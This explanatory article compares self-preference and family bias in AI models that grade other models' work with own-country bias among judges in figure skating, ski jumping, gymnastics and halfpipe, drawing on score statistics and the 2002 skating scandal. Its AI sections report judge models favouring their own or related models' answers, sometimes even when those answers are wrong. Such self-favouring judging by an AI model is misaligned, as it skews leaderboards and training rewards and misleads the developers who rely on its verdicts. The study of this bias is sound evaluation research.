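# Self-preference and affiliation bias when AI models grade AI models, compared with bias in sports judging

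## How judging panels and model judges work

A judge model is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that responds in text) used to score or compare work, usually work written by other models. The model whose work it grades is the candidate. When the judge and candidate are the same model or come from the same company, two biases are possible. Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own output more than the quality of that output warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards the output of other models from the same developer or model line.

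Judged sports have long had a version of this problem. In figure skating, gymnastics and diving, judges decide the result by marking what they saw, and some of them share a country with the athlete. Braeunig (2025), in the research review *National bias in international sports judging*, puts such sports at about 30 percent of Olympic events. The bias researchers have studied most is the compatriot premium, which is the extra marks a judge gives an athlete from the judge's own country, compared with what the other judges give the same performance.

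### Panels and the rules that combine their marks

Freeski halfpipe is about the simplest case. A skier does jumps and tricks down a long trough of snow, and each judge scores the whole run with one integer from 0 to 100. The guidelines list five criteria (execution, difficulty, amplitude, variety, progression) but also leave room for personal preference. The international ski federation requires every judge on a panel to represent a different country, so a skier can have at most one compatriot on the panel. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, collected 5,305 runs from the major competitions between 2013 and 2024, and in half of them no judge shared the skier's nationality.

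A rule then turns the marks into a score. The plain average is the sum of the marks divided by the number of judges. The median is the middle mark when the marks are put in order, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of judges is even. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest marks and averages the rest. Trimming from both ends until only one or two marks remain, then averaging what is left, gives the median. Halfpipe panels had five judges and used a plain average until the 2018/19 season, when the federation switched to six judges, occasionally seven, and a trimmed mean.

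On one result sheet from the years when the highest and lowest marks were dropped, a first run received 93, 93, 90, 94, 90 and 92. The plain average of these marks is 92.00, and the median is 92.5, halfway between the two middle marks, 92 and 93. Trimming removes the 94 and one of the two 90s, chosen at random. The remaining four marks also average 92.00, which was the official score.

So on this run the choice of rule hardly matters. It matters more on the same skier's third run, where one judge was a long way from the others:

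| Run | Marks | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93, 93, 90, 94, 90, 92 | 92.00 | 92.5 | 92.00 |
| Third | 60, 58, 56, 53, 60, 42 | 54.83 | 57 | 56.75 |

The lone 42 pulls the plain average more than two points below the median, while the trimmed mean excludes it and is close to the median. But a dropped mark can still change the score. If the judge who gave 92 on the first run had given 97 instead, the rule would drop the 97 and count the 94 it would otherwise have dropped, raising the trimmed mean from 92.00 to 92.50.

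Figure skating also trims marks, but it has far more of them. *Taste or Strategy?* (Liu and Shen, 2026) describes the current system. A separate technical panel identifies each jump, spin or step sequence, which sets its base value. The judges, normally nine of them, grade the execution of each element from −5 to +5, then mark three broader components (composition, presentation and skating skills) on a scale up to 10. Trimming is done separately for each element and component, so a judge can lose a mark on one jump and have all the others count. At the world championships and in the individual Olympic events, a draw picks thirteen national federations, and then nine of their judges for the first of the competition's two segments. The remaining four judge the second segment with five of the original nine. Whether a skater faces a judge from their own country is therefore partly random, which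 is very useful to researchers.

### Three ways to ask a model for a verdict

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) compare three common formats for a judge model in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In direct assessment, the judge model rates a single answer on a numerical scale, much as a halfpipe judge does. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same request. In rubric-based evaluation, it checks an answer against a list of conditions and returns a yes or no on each. Some conditions are easy to check, such as "no commas", while others require judgment, such as whether a medical answer strikes the right tone.

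Numerical scales have a calibration problem, since one judge's 7 may be another's 9. Pairwise comparison avoids that problem, but the order of the answers considerably affects which one a judge model picks. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) gave judge models from four open-weight families (models that anyone can download) each pair of answers in both orders. The winner changed with the order in 55.4 percent of cases. The usual remedy is to run both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, which is fair but discards any information the judge had about that pair. A rubric doesn't require a numerical scale or a second answer, and it leaves a record of why an answer lost points. Developers have adopted rubrics for those reasons, though Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference persists even when a program could check every condition.

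Elo ratings, which are used in chess and rise with wins and fall with losses, can turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a current example in which a panel of judge models compares candidates' work on 220 professional tasks, and the results become Elo scores. This is one of the closer matches to an Olympic panel among the systems now in use.

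The main reasons to use models as judges are time and money. Those 220 tasks come from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of office and professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) hired people with experience in each occupation to compare models' output with a human expert's. A comparison took over an hour on average, and each model needed nine per task. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about 2,000 hours of expert time if each took a separate hour, and the work has to be repeated for every new model. The team also trained a grading model to imitate the experts. It agreed with them 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, and OpenAI still recommends human graders.

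Rubrics further increase the amount of grading. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct grading criteria, and judges must grade each new model's answers from scratch.

*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, describes how its team chose a model judge. Three judge models and two human experts graded the same answers on 101 tasks, and the team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the models scored about 0.60 against the experts, who scored 0.59 against each other. Of those two models, the team chose o4-mini because it cost less to run. This is a sensible way to find an accurate judge, but it is a poor test of impartiality. The answers came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and o4-mini is also an OpenAI model. Because the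 agreement figure pools the grades for both candidates, it would not reveal a modest bias towards GPT-5.

A judge model's bias can affect more than leaderboards, because developers also use its verdicts to choose training data and as the reward in training, where a model learns to produce whatever scores well. In a small example of a judge working inside the product, Patwardhan and colleagues improved GPT-5's results partly by having it attempt a task four times and letting a GPT-5 judge choose which attempt to keep.

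### A judge's country and a model's lineage

The comparison with sport depends on treating a judge model's developer and lineage as the equivalent of a sports judge's country. A lineage is a line of models that often share training methods and much of their training data. Pombal and colleagues count two models as relatives if they belong to the same family, such as the 27-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3.

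Researchers can also measure bias in model judges the way they measure it in sports judges. To find a compatriot premium, they hold the performance fixed and check whether the judge from the athlete's country scored it higher than the other judges did. Awuni and colleagues do the same with model families. They show that comparing how often a judge picks its own family with how often it picks others mostly measures which family writes good answers. By that measure, the Qwen judge looked heavily biased and the Yi judge hardly at all, because Qwen was the strongest candidate and Yi the weakest. When they compared different judges on the same candidate, the two looked about equally biased.

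The comparison between sports judges and model judges is inexact in two ways. A sports judge's nationality is on record, but models are related to varying degrees because developers train them on other models' output and on similar data, and there is no agreed way to measure how related they are. Skating judges also don't score their own performances, so sport has no equivalent of self-preference in the strict sense, and the sports evidence bears most directly on family preference.

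### Favouritism, taste and information

Suppose a judge gives a compatriot two points more than anyone else on the panel does. Liu and Shen list three explanations. The judge may want the compatriot to win, which is favouritism. The judge may share the compatriot's taste, having learned what good skating looks like in the same national system. Or the judge may have better information from watching this skater at domestic competitions for years. Knowing a skater well could just as easily lower the mark, but the argument is that a cautious judge gives a lower mark when unsure how good a skater is. Unfamiliar skaters therefore lose a little compared with equally good skaters the judge knows.

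All three look the same on the score sheet, because nobody observes the true quality of the performance and the judges will not disclose their motives.

Opinions differ on how much of the premium judges give their compatriots is deliberate. The international equestrian federation says patriotic marking is a nationalistic attitude and has nothing to do with psychology. Braeunig finds a good deal of research that does point to psychological causes, including experiments in which gymnastics judges gave higher scores to gymnasts they had seen before. One argument for shared culture rather than politics is that East and West German skating judges scored alike during the Cold War, but Braeunig considers the statistics in the study behind it badly flawed. Zitzewitz, an economist who has written two papers on bias in skating, thinks some bias is probably inevitable in judged sports (*How ski jumping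 gets Olympic judging right*, 2014).

A factor that matters only to a partisan judge can separate the explanations. Liu and Shen use the start order, which is drawn at random in some competitions. A judge has a much better idea of what score a compatriot needs if the compatriot starts late rather than early. Taste and familiarity cannot depend on a random draw. Liu and Shen find that the premium changes with the start number, so at least part of it is strategic.

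The same three explanations apply to models, in altered form. Favouritism would mean that the judge model favours an answer because it or a related model wrote it. Taste could play a part too, since a model trained to write in a certain way may well rate that way of writing highly in other answers. In line with this, Awuni and colleagues found that a judge model gave text from its own family roughly twice the probability per token (a word or piece of a word) that it gave text from other families. Judges also tended to favour answers that were more predictable to them, though the researchers describe this link as an association, not a cause.

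A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model which beats a much weaker rival every time could correctly choose its own answer every time and still be called narcissistic. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates legitimate self-preference from the harmful kind, in which the judge model picks its own answer although the other one is better. Telling them apart requires a gold label, a verdict that can be treated as correct, such as the computed answer to a mathematics problem. The harmful kind persists particularly on problems that the judge model itself got wrong. The information explanation for bias in sports judging does not fit these cases neatly, because the judge model has worse information about its own answer.

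### Where the motives differ

Braeunig describes sports judges as serving both an international federation, which demands impartiality, and a national one, which wants its athletes to win and may decide who gets the next good assignment. Career worries can also discourage bias, since a judge whose marks are always out of line attracts attention. Krumer and colleagues suggest that this may be part of how trimming works. The halfpipe result sheet names the judges and strikes out the dropped marks, so anyone can see whose mark did not count. This gives judges who worry about looking biased a reason to stay closer to the rest of the panel.

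A judge model has no federation or next assignment, and it may have no comparable motive. If so, safeguards that rely on a judge's fear of exposure will not work on it. A trimmed mean still removes extreme marks, but it is not clear that a model would be embarrassed by having a mark struck out. A developer could retrain a judge model that gave biased verdicts, though that is closer to replacing the judge than to deterring it. Lacking a motive also has an advantage, because a judge that is not trying to get a particular candidate through has no reason to inflate its marks while keeping them low enough to avoid the trim.

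### Two meanings of anonymity

People use "anonymization" for two different safeguards: judge anonymity, which keeps the public from knowing which judge gave which mark, and author masking, which keeps the judge from knowing who produced the work.

Figure skating judging was anonymous until the end of the 2015/16 season. Like a secret ballot, anonymity was meant to make it harder for a federation to punish its judge for voting honestly. But it also prevented outsiders from seeing how each judge voted, and Braeunig notes that it may simply hide bias. A judge model has no federation that could punish it, so anonymity would probably not provide the same protection.

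Hiding a competitor's identity is close to impossible in skating, because the judges can see the skater. Names can be removed from written work, but the style may still reveal the author. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files they gave human graders, but warned that the graders might still guess, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. It is also unclear whether judge models respond to the name. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared masked and named versions and found that hiding the names made very little difference to self-preference.

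## Own-country bias in the score sheets of judged sports

At the 2022 Winter Olympics, snowboarding judges gave riders from their own country an average of 52.4 points out of 100 and other riders 50.2. Better riding by the judges' compatriots may explain some of this gap. *Patriotic bias in sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) compared each judge's score with the rest of the panel's scores for the same run and found that only 0.36 points of the gap remained.

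### Comparing judges on the same performance

Suppose a judge gives a skater from their own country 84 points and the other judges average 81. They all watched the same performance, so its quality doesn't explain the 3-point difference. But the judge may score all skaters generously. If the judge also scores foreign skaters 1 point above the other judges on average, the extra amount given to the compatriot is 2 points.

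A regression does this for thousands of marks at once. Liu and Shen write it as

$$Y_{ijp} = \beta C_{ij} + \lambda_p + \alpha_j + \varepsilon_{ijp}$$

Here $Y_{ijp}$ is the mark that judge $j$ gives skater $i$ for performance $p$, and $C_{ij}$ is 1 if the two come from the same federation and 0 otherwise. The performance fixed effect $\lambda_p$ is a separate constant for each performance that represents how good it was, and $\alpha_j$ represents how generous judge $j$ is in general. The compatriot premium is $\beta$, and $\varepsilon_{ijp}$ is what the other terms don't explain.

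Braeunig's research review covers 34 studies that tested for a compatriot premium, and half of them made no adjustment for generosity, $\alpha_j$. Twelve of the others used regressions of this kind, and all twelve found a premium, though not in every discipline they covered. The comparable premiums range from 13 to 50 percent of the within-performance standard deviation, which measures how much judges typically differ over a single performance. A premium of that size wouldn't stand out on one score sheet, because honest judges often differ by more.

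### How large the premium is

In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, Zitzewitz (2006) found that judges in both figure skating and ski jumping gave a scoring premium to athletes from their own country. The skating sample had 2,976 performances from 16 competitions in the 2000/01 and 2001/02 seasons. In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, Zitzewitz (2012) put the skating premium at 0.45 within-performance standard deviations. Judges' totals for a performance had a standard deviation of 0.35 points out of 12, so the premium was roughly 0.16 points. A researcher needs only 20 to 25 performances to detect a bias that large.

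In ski jumping, instruments measure the distance and five judges mark the style. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2022), in *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, examined every World Cup, world championship and Olympic competition from 2010/11 to 2016/17 and again found that judges gave their compatriots significantly higher marks. Science Norway's *Ski jumping judges favour contestants from their own nations* reports that the study used 76,775 marks from 203 competitions. Of the twelve countries with the most data, only Norway and Finland had judges who did not favour their compatriots. Russian judges favoured theirs the most, by an average of 0.22 points, which is substantial given that the standard deviation of the marks for a single jump was only 0.3. An extra half point on a little under half of the compatriots' jumps would produce that average.

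Judges from countries that rank as more corrupt on an international index also favored their own country's athletes more. Science Norway suggests this is because countries differ in how readily people accept rule-breaking for their own side. The finding is not evidence that any judge took a bribe.

Gymnastics judges agree much more closely on excellent routines than on mediocre ones. In men's artistic gymnastics, a judge's typical error was 0.31 points on a routine worth 7.0 and 0.09 on one worth 9.5, so an extra tenth of a point matters much more for a medal contender than for a weak routine. *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) therefore measures the premium as a multiple of the typical error at each level of performance. It analyzes about 106,000 marks from 21 competitions and uses the panel's median as the true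 quality of a routine.

| Discipline | Marks | Premium, all gymnasts | Premium, top eight finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 46,748 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Women's artistic | 23,515 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Rhythmic | 17,673 | 0.34 | 0.30* |
| Aerobic | 6,396 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Acrobatic | 4,874 | 0.04* | 0.08* |
| Trampoline | 7,278 | −0.05* | 0.02* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

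For the best male gymnasts, the 0.68 equals 0.06 to 0.15 points, depending on the apparatus. National averages can mislead. South Korean judges in men's artistic gymnastics averaged 0.71 and Dutch judges −0.12, but both countries had good and bad judges. Some judges in the sample had a premium two or three times the size of a typical error.

To see whether this bias changed results, Heiniger and Mercier recalculated the artistic gymnastics finals without the compatriots' marks. Removing them hardly mattered in single-apparatus finals, where the international federation avoids seating compatriots and only 4 of 740 performances had one on the panel. All-around finals need more judges, and 330 of 1,990 performances had a compatriot on the panel. Leaving out those marks changed the ranking in 42 percent of the all-around finals but changed the podium only once, at a competition in 2013. The 42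 percent probably overstates the effect of bias, because dropping any judge's mark would reorder some nearly tied gymnasts.

### Ten seasons of skating scores

Liu and Shen have the most detailed data. They cover the 172 major international competitions from 2016/17 to 2025/26, in which 620 judges marked 23,254 performances, for a total of 206,983 judge-performance pairs.

A judge's score for a skater is the score the skater would have received if the whole panel had agreed with that judge. Dividing it by a top score for the same season, discipline and segment puts men's free skates and ice dances on one scale. On this scale, the compatriot premium is 1.73 percent. If the top score is 200, that is about 3.5 points on the compatriot judge's card and a little under 0.4 points in a plain average of nine judges' scores.

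Judges give compatriots a larger premium where they have more room for interpretation. The premium is about 2.7 percent in ice dance, which relies less on jumps, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 percent in the men's event. In singles skating, judges favour compatriots more on step and choreographic sequences than on jumps and spins. The average premium fell from 2.43 percent in the first two seasons to 1.44 percent in the last five.

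The bias is also widespread. Among judges with enough data for a separate estimate, the median premium was 1.65 percent, and a tenth of the judges had premiums above 3.30 percent. Sixty judges had a premium that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of judges tested, and no judge had a significant bias against compatriots.

Compatriot judges have a modest effect on a skater's placement. At championships and Olympics, a compatriot judge in both segments moved a skater up by about three quarters of a place, in fields that averaged 30 skaters. Liu and Shen found it much harder to tell whether compatriot judges also change who reaches the podium.

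A compatriot on the technical panel, which sets the base values, may raise a skater's score more than a compatriot judge does. Skaters scored 0.37 percent higher when the technical controller, who supervises that panel, came from their own federation, and that full difference carries into the final score. In the same regression, compatriot judges' own marks were 1.86 percent higher, but averaging over nine judges reduces that to about 0.2 percent in the final score. The estimate for the controller is less certain, though, because it loses some statistical significance under a stricter test and Zitzewitz found no such effect in scores from 2003 to 2009.

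### Evidence of strategy

None of these figures separates favouritism from shared taste or familiarity, so Liu and Shen turned to random start orders, which are used mostly in the first segment of junior competitions. Under those orders the premium averaged 1.64 percent, but it fell from 1.99 percent for the first skater to 1.29 percent for the last.

If taste and familiarity matter equally at every starting position, together they can explain at most the 1.29 percent premium that remains for the last starter. At least a fifth of the average premium then needs another explanation. Liu and Shen attribute this part to strategy, since judges know more about the scores to beat when a compatriot skates late.

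This is plausible, but judges who know a skater from home may also rely on that knowledge more at the start, when they have few other performances to compare. The premium would then fade even if judges were not acting strategically. The theory also doesn't firmly predict a decline in the premium, since a judge who can see that two more points would win a medal has more reason to give them.

The evidence on rivals is harder to explain without bias. Earlier studies usually treated athletes who finished next to each other as rivals, which is circular because a judge who marks a rival down also changes who finishes next to whom. Liu and Shen instead define rivals as skaters from different federations who start within three places of each other. In the second segment the leaders skate last, so neighbours in the start order are often competing for the same places. In that segment, judges marked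 their compatriots' rivals down by an average of 0.20 percent, about an eighth of the compatriot premium.

A skater can have only one compatriot judge in a segment but can face several judges whose compatriots are rivals. With three or four such judges, the competitor penalties add up to 36 to 48 percent of a compatriot premium. The true figure is probably higher, because start order is only a rough guide to who is competing with whom.

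The penalty also depends on whether it can still help the compatriot. Liu and Shen count a compatriot who has already skated as in contention if the skater is in the top three so far. In a second segment, the skater must also have been in the top eight after the first.

| Second segment | Effect on the rival's score |
|---|---|
| Rival skates before the compatriot | −0.26 percent |
| Rival skates after a compatriot who is in contention | −0.26 percent |
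| Rival skates after a compatriot who is out of contention | +0.01 percent |

If judges merely disliked other countries' styles, they would have no reason to stop penalizing those skaters once their compatriot was out of the running. The penalty also grows with the compatriot's chances, from about zero when the compatriot skates first to about half a percent when the compatriot skates last. However, Liu and Shen found no clear penalty in first segments, even where the start order followed the world standings.

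The evidence for a competitor penalty is weaker in gymnastics. In one analysis, Heiniger and Mercier found no significant penalty in any discipline. According to Braeunig's review, they did find one in women's artistic and rhythmic gymnastics in their 2021 analysis, but it was only 5 to 7 percent of the within-performance standard deviation. In both analyses they defined rivals by finishing place, which may have hidden part of any penalty.

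Skating judges may also have responded to who else was on the panel. Between 2018/19 and 2021/22, the second-segment premium was 0.42 percent higher when all the rivals still to skate had a compatriot judge than when none did. Liu and Shen found no comparable response from 2022/23 on.

### Judges and athletes from the same system

Even if the start-order argument is right, taste and familiarity could still account for nearly four fifths of the premium. Braeunig suggests that these come from a shared upbringing in the sport. Skaters and judges both start in local clubs and work their way up through a national federation, so they know each other and learn the same idea of good skating. Snowboarders travel early, train abroad and learn tricks from an international community. If this theory is right, the bias should be larger in skating than in snowboarding.

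At the 2022 Olympics, the own-country premium was 0.12 standard deviations in skating and 0.01 in snowboarding, but the snowboarding figure comes from only eight judges. Braeunig points out that skating judges have a more complex task, and that national federations nominate them, while the international federation appoints snowboarding judges directly.

Another problem is that bias is measured in standard deviations of all the scores at the Games. In snowboarding, one standard deviation was 28 points out of 100, which makes almost any bias look tiny. The gap between the sports might be considerably smaller if bias were measured against judges' disagreement over a single run.

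The evidence from ski jumping supports the theory better. Scholten, Schneemann and Deutscher, in *The Impact of Age on Nationality Bias and Cultural Proximity Bias*, found that judges also favour jumpers from culturally similar countries, whose success does not obviously benefit the judge's own federation. Braeunig notes that younger judges were less biased, and links this to the sport being more international when they entered it.

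For judge models, which have no federation to please, this may be the more useful account of the two.

### Whether judges trade votes

In vote trading, a judge raises the marks of a colleague's compatriot in return for the same favour. It was the central allegation in the scandal at the 2002 Olympics. To detect it, researchers have to compare the marks a skater gets from foreign judges at competitions with and without a compatriot on the panel. Comparing judges' marks for the same performance doesn't help, because if every judge raises the mark, the differences between them stay the same.

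Zitzewitz reports that in the 2000–2002 data, foreign judges gave higher marks when the skater had a compatriot on the panel. Each foreign judge's increase was about a third of the compatriot judge's. On a panel of nine, if the compatriot adds three units, the other eight judges add about one each, so they supply about 8/11, or 73 percent, of the advantage. This matches Zitzewitz's estimate of 70 to 75 percent. The marks also fitted two voting blocs: Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States in one, and France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine in the other.

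This method's weakness is that skaters change between competitions. A federation may be more eager to send a judge when its skater is in good form, and the skater's marks would then be higher for legitimate reasons. Liu and Shen therefore added controls, including past championship results, choreographers and music. Without these controls, they estimated that each foreign judge gave a colleague's compatriot an extra 0.27 percent. With them, the estimate fell to 0.135 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect remained significant only in the marks for the broader program components.

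That is much weaker evidence for vote trading, but it doesn't rule out the practice. An extra 0.135 percent from each of the eight other judges adds up to 1.08 percent, compared with 1.86 percent from the compatriot judge, so the other judges would still supply 37 percent of the total advantage. The data are consistent with no effect from the other judges and with an effect somewhat larger than 0.135 percent each.

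There are also reasons not to dismiss the older result. It came from only two seasons, so skaters had less time to improve than they would over ten. In the 2003–2009 scores, Zitzewitz found that skaters with a compatriot on the panel did not have programs with a higher base value, as they might have if they were in better form. Skaters also gained 0.09 points from a compatriot judging a different discipline at the same event, compared with 0.39 from one on their own panel. It is quite possible that vote trading was common around 2002 and has since declined.

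Krumer and colleagues found no sign of vote trading in ski jumping. Jumpers who had a compatriot on the panel did not get significantly different marks from the other judges. Zitzewitz had earlier found that ski jumping judges marked in a way that offset their colleagues' favouritism, which is the opposite of vote trading. Even in skating, higher marks for a colleague's compatriot don't prove that judges traded votes, since courtesy would have the same effect.

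### What score records cannot show

One score sheet can prove little about a judge, as the 2026 Olympic ice dance event shows. Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France beat Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States by 0.46 points in the rhythm dance and 0.97 in the free dance. Liu and Shen note that the French judge scored the French couple 7.71 points ahead in the free dance, while five of the other eight judges scored the Americans ahead. The Associated Press and NBC reported the International Skating Union's response that a range of scores on a panel is normal. The American federation did not appeal within the 24 hours allowed.

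Honest error could explain a gap of 7.71 points, because judges at this event disagreed a lot. Their free dance scores for a single couple had a standard deviation of 3.62 points. If honest errors are that large and independent from one couple to the next, a given judge would favour the French couple by at least this much a little less than one time in ten. Repeated gaps like this from the same judge would be stronger evidence of bias, but a sincere preference for the couple's style could also produce them.

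Evidence about individual judges is generally limited because most of them score few athletes from their own country. Liu and Shen decline to rank judges or identify the biased ones. Statistical tests are more likely to flag judges from large federations who sit on many panels, and estimates for other judges are unstable.

Researchers also cannot tell from score records whose mark was right. Zitzewitz acknowledges that a judge from the athlete's own country might be correcting for the other judges' unfair bias. Gymnastics officials review routines on video after competitions, which could provide something close to a gold label, but the federation did not give Heiniger and Mercier enough of these reviews to use. Researchers who study judge models can choose tasks with gold labels.

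A bias that the whole panel shares is even harder to find. Skaters competing at home score about 0.74 percent higher, and Liu and Shen found that foreign judges give them more of this advantage than the home country's own judge does. Comparing judges on the same performance would miss most of it, because the performance fixed effect, which is meant to capture quality, also includes any bias the judges share. Comparing competitions reveals the advantage but not how much of it is bias, since skaters may perform better at home. Similarly, if all the models on a judging panel give higher scores to the same style of answer, their agreement would look like evidence of quality, and comparing their scores would not reveal the bias.

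## What happened when sports changed their judging rules

Researchers can measure judges' bias using scores given under one set of rules, but to learn whether other rules would have reduced it, they need a sport that changed its rules. Figure skating rebuilt its judging system after a scandal in 2002, and freeski halfpipe began dropping the highest and lowest marks in the 2018/19 season. But neither sport's federation ran a controlled experiment, and both changed more than one thing at about the same time.

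### The 2002 scandal

At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, the Russian pair Elena Berezhnaya and Anton Sikharulidze beat the Canadians Jamie Sale and David Pelletier by five judges to four. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Skating Decision Reversed*, the Russians made a technical error and the Canadians skated flawlessly. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, said her federation had pressured her to put the Russians first, allegedly in exchange for a Russian vote for a French couple in ice dance. Within days, the Canadians also received gold medals and the International Skating Union (ISU) suspended Le Gougne.

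CBS News' *French Skategate Pair Frozen Out* (2002) reports that in April, after hearing 13 witnesses, the ISU banned Le Gougne and the head of the French federation, Didier Gailhaguet, for three years. It found that she had voted on his orders. Both denied wrongdoing, and Le Gougne had withdrawn her original story, saying ISU officials had harassed her into it. The ISU's president, Ottavio Cinquanta, had said in February that there was no evidence of Russian involvement, and the trade itself remained an allegation.

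The scoring system of the time made a single vote very important. Judges gave marks up to 6.0, but these were used only to rank the skaters, and the majority's ranking decided the result. A pair that five of nine judges ranked first would win even if the other four ranked it last. Zitzewitz notes that this protects skaters well against a biased minority, since a mark far above a rival's has no more effect than one slightly above it. But it may also encourage judges to form a majority, because five votes can control the result.

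### What the federation changed

The first changes came in the 2002/03 season, when the ISU stopped disclosing which judge gave which mark, enlarged the panels at major championships from 9 judges to 14, and had a computer randomly choose the nine judges whose marks would count. A points code, the basis of today's scoring system, followed at Grand Prix events in 2003/04 and at all events a season later. A trimmed mean of the judges' marks replaced the majority vote on rankings. Panels at major championships shrank to 12 judges. The computer drew nine of them, and dropping the highest and lowest of their marks left seven.

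Delegates approved the first reform by 39 votes to 8, though few of them understood it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Some Movement Toward Reform*. They had rejected an American proposal to use the judges' median mark after a Slovak delegate showed a table of hypothetical results in which the median produced unjust placings. They also disliked an Australian plan to drop the two highest and two lowest marks, because it seemed to leave too few judges with too much power. Sally Anne Stapleford, who chaired the figure skating technical committee, had a similar concern about the approved reform, because only nine of the 14 marks would count and five judges would still be a majority.

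If five of the 14 judges have agreed on a winner and the other nine all prefer someone else, the five win only when the computer picks all of them, which happens about 6 percent of the time. If all 14 votes counted, they would never win, because a majority takes eight. The draw does help against a larger bloc. Eight conspirators would always win a full count but would win only about 76 percent of the draws, and it would take ten to guarantee a win under the draw. This was the ISU's argument for random selection, and it is correct for larger blocs. Against a small bloc, however, all the protection comes from the larger panel, and the draw slightly weakens it.

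Random selection does even less to limit the effect of a single biased judge. Ignoring the trimming, a judge on a panel of 12 has a three-in-four chance of being one of the nine whose scores count, and then has one ninth of the vote. On average, that gives the judge one twelfth of the vote, the same as if all 12 judges counted. The average bias is therefore unchanged, but skaters now benefit from it in some draws and not in others.

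The draw also adds noise. Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance* points out that there are 220 ways to pick nine judges from 12, and each can give a different score. In Zitzewitz's data from the points code, judges' totals for the same performance had a standard deviation of 4.45 points. Dropping three of 12 totals at random would therefore move the average by about 0.74 points in a typical draw, again ignoring the trimming. That is about as large as the 0.61-point advantage that Zitzewitz estimated for having a compatriot judge, although some of it would cancel between two skaters if the same judges were dropped for both. At the 2006 world championships, the silver and bronze medallists in pairs would have changed places if the computer had not dropped any judges.

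### The argument over anonymity

Judges who trade votes need to know that the other side has kept its promise. If nobody can see which judge gave which mark, a judge can agree to a deal under pressure and then mark honestly. The ISU's official reason for anonymity, given in Sportcal's *Major Decisions Taken at 50th ISU Congress*, was to reduce the risk of outside influence on judges. Anonymity does not fully prevent vote trading, since two judges could agree in advance on an unusual mark and look for it on the score sheet.

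Anonymity also stops outsiders from checking the judges. The American federation opposed it for this reason and kept named marks at its own national competitions. The ISU promised extensive internal monitoring instead. Zitzewitz doubts this is an adequate substitute, because a federation with sole access to the data can be captured by interested parties, or monitor judges badly, without anyone noticing. When the marks are public, any number of outsiders can analyse them and correct each other.

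Some of the ISU's changes are hard to explain as measures against collusion. It removed judges' countries, and the link between judges and marks, from some score sheets it had already published. In 2010 it began shuffling the columns in which the marks appeared, which made it harder to work out how the random draw had affected a result. Neither step would have done much to hinder judges who wanted to enforce a deal, and Zitzewitz suggests that the aim may have been to reduce the appearance of corruption.

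### Measuring bias without the judges' names

Anonymity ruled out the usual method of comparing a compatriot judge's mark with the other marks for the same performance. But the panel's membership was still known, or Zitzewitz could work it out, so it was possible to compare a skater's scores with and without a compatriot on the panel:

$$s_{crp} = b\,J_{cr} + a_c + n_r + e_{crp}$$

Here $s_{crp}$ is the panel's score for skater $c$ in performance $p$ of round $r$, and $J_{cr}$ is 1 if the skater had a compatriot on the panel and 0 otherwise. The constant $a_c$ is how good the skater usually is, $n_r$ is how generous the marking was in that round, and $e_{crp}$ is whatever is left over. The advantage of having a compatriot on the panel is $b$. It combines the compatriot's own favouritism with any help from the other judges, including vote trading, and does not show how much comes from each.

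Because anonymity came before the points code, Zitzewitz could compare three periods:

| | Named marks, old scoring | Anonymous marks, old scoring | Anonymous marks, points code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasons | 2000/01–2001/02 | 2002/03–2003/04 | 2003/04–2008/09 |
| Events | 16 | 23 | 107 |
| Performances | 2,976 | 3,678 | 15,159 |
| Average panel size | 8.4 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| Advantage in points (standard error) | 0.053 (0.043) | 0.064 (0.035) | 0.612 (0.215) |
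| Advantage relative to the spread between skaters | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.051 |

The last row shows the advantage divided by the standard deviation of different skaters' scores in the same round, so that it can be compared across the two scoring systems.

After the ISU hid judges' names, the advantage rose by about 20 percent, from 0.053 to 0.064 points. It should have fallen slightly, because each judge counts for less on a larger panel. Zitzewitz calculates that if judges had behaved as before, the advantage would be only about 6 percent larger on a panel of eight than on a panel of 11, so adjusting for panel size makes little difference. Larger panels should also have discouraged bias, because each judge had less influence and more colleagues to be compared with.

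The rise was not statistically significant. If the two samples are treated as independent, the difference of 0.011 points has a standard error of about 0.055, so the figures are consistent with anonymity having eliminated the advantage or tripled it. Zitzewitz concludes that going back to named marks would reduce bias, but this comparison cannot support that. There is no sign that anonymity achieved its purpose. Anonymity also began in the same season as random selection and larger panels, just after a scandal that might have made judges more careful anyway.

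The method assumes that skaters don't perform better when they have a compatriot on the panel. Under the points code, a compatriot's presence had no noticeable effect on the base values, which come from a formula, or on the deductions for obvious faults such as falls. The estimated effects were 0.023 and −0.006 points, both well within the margin of error. But the judges' marks for execution and overall quality rose. Zitzewitz also tested whether skaters scored higher when they shared an initial with a judge, which should make no difference, and found no effect.

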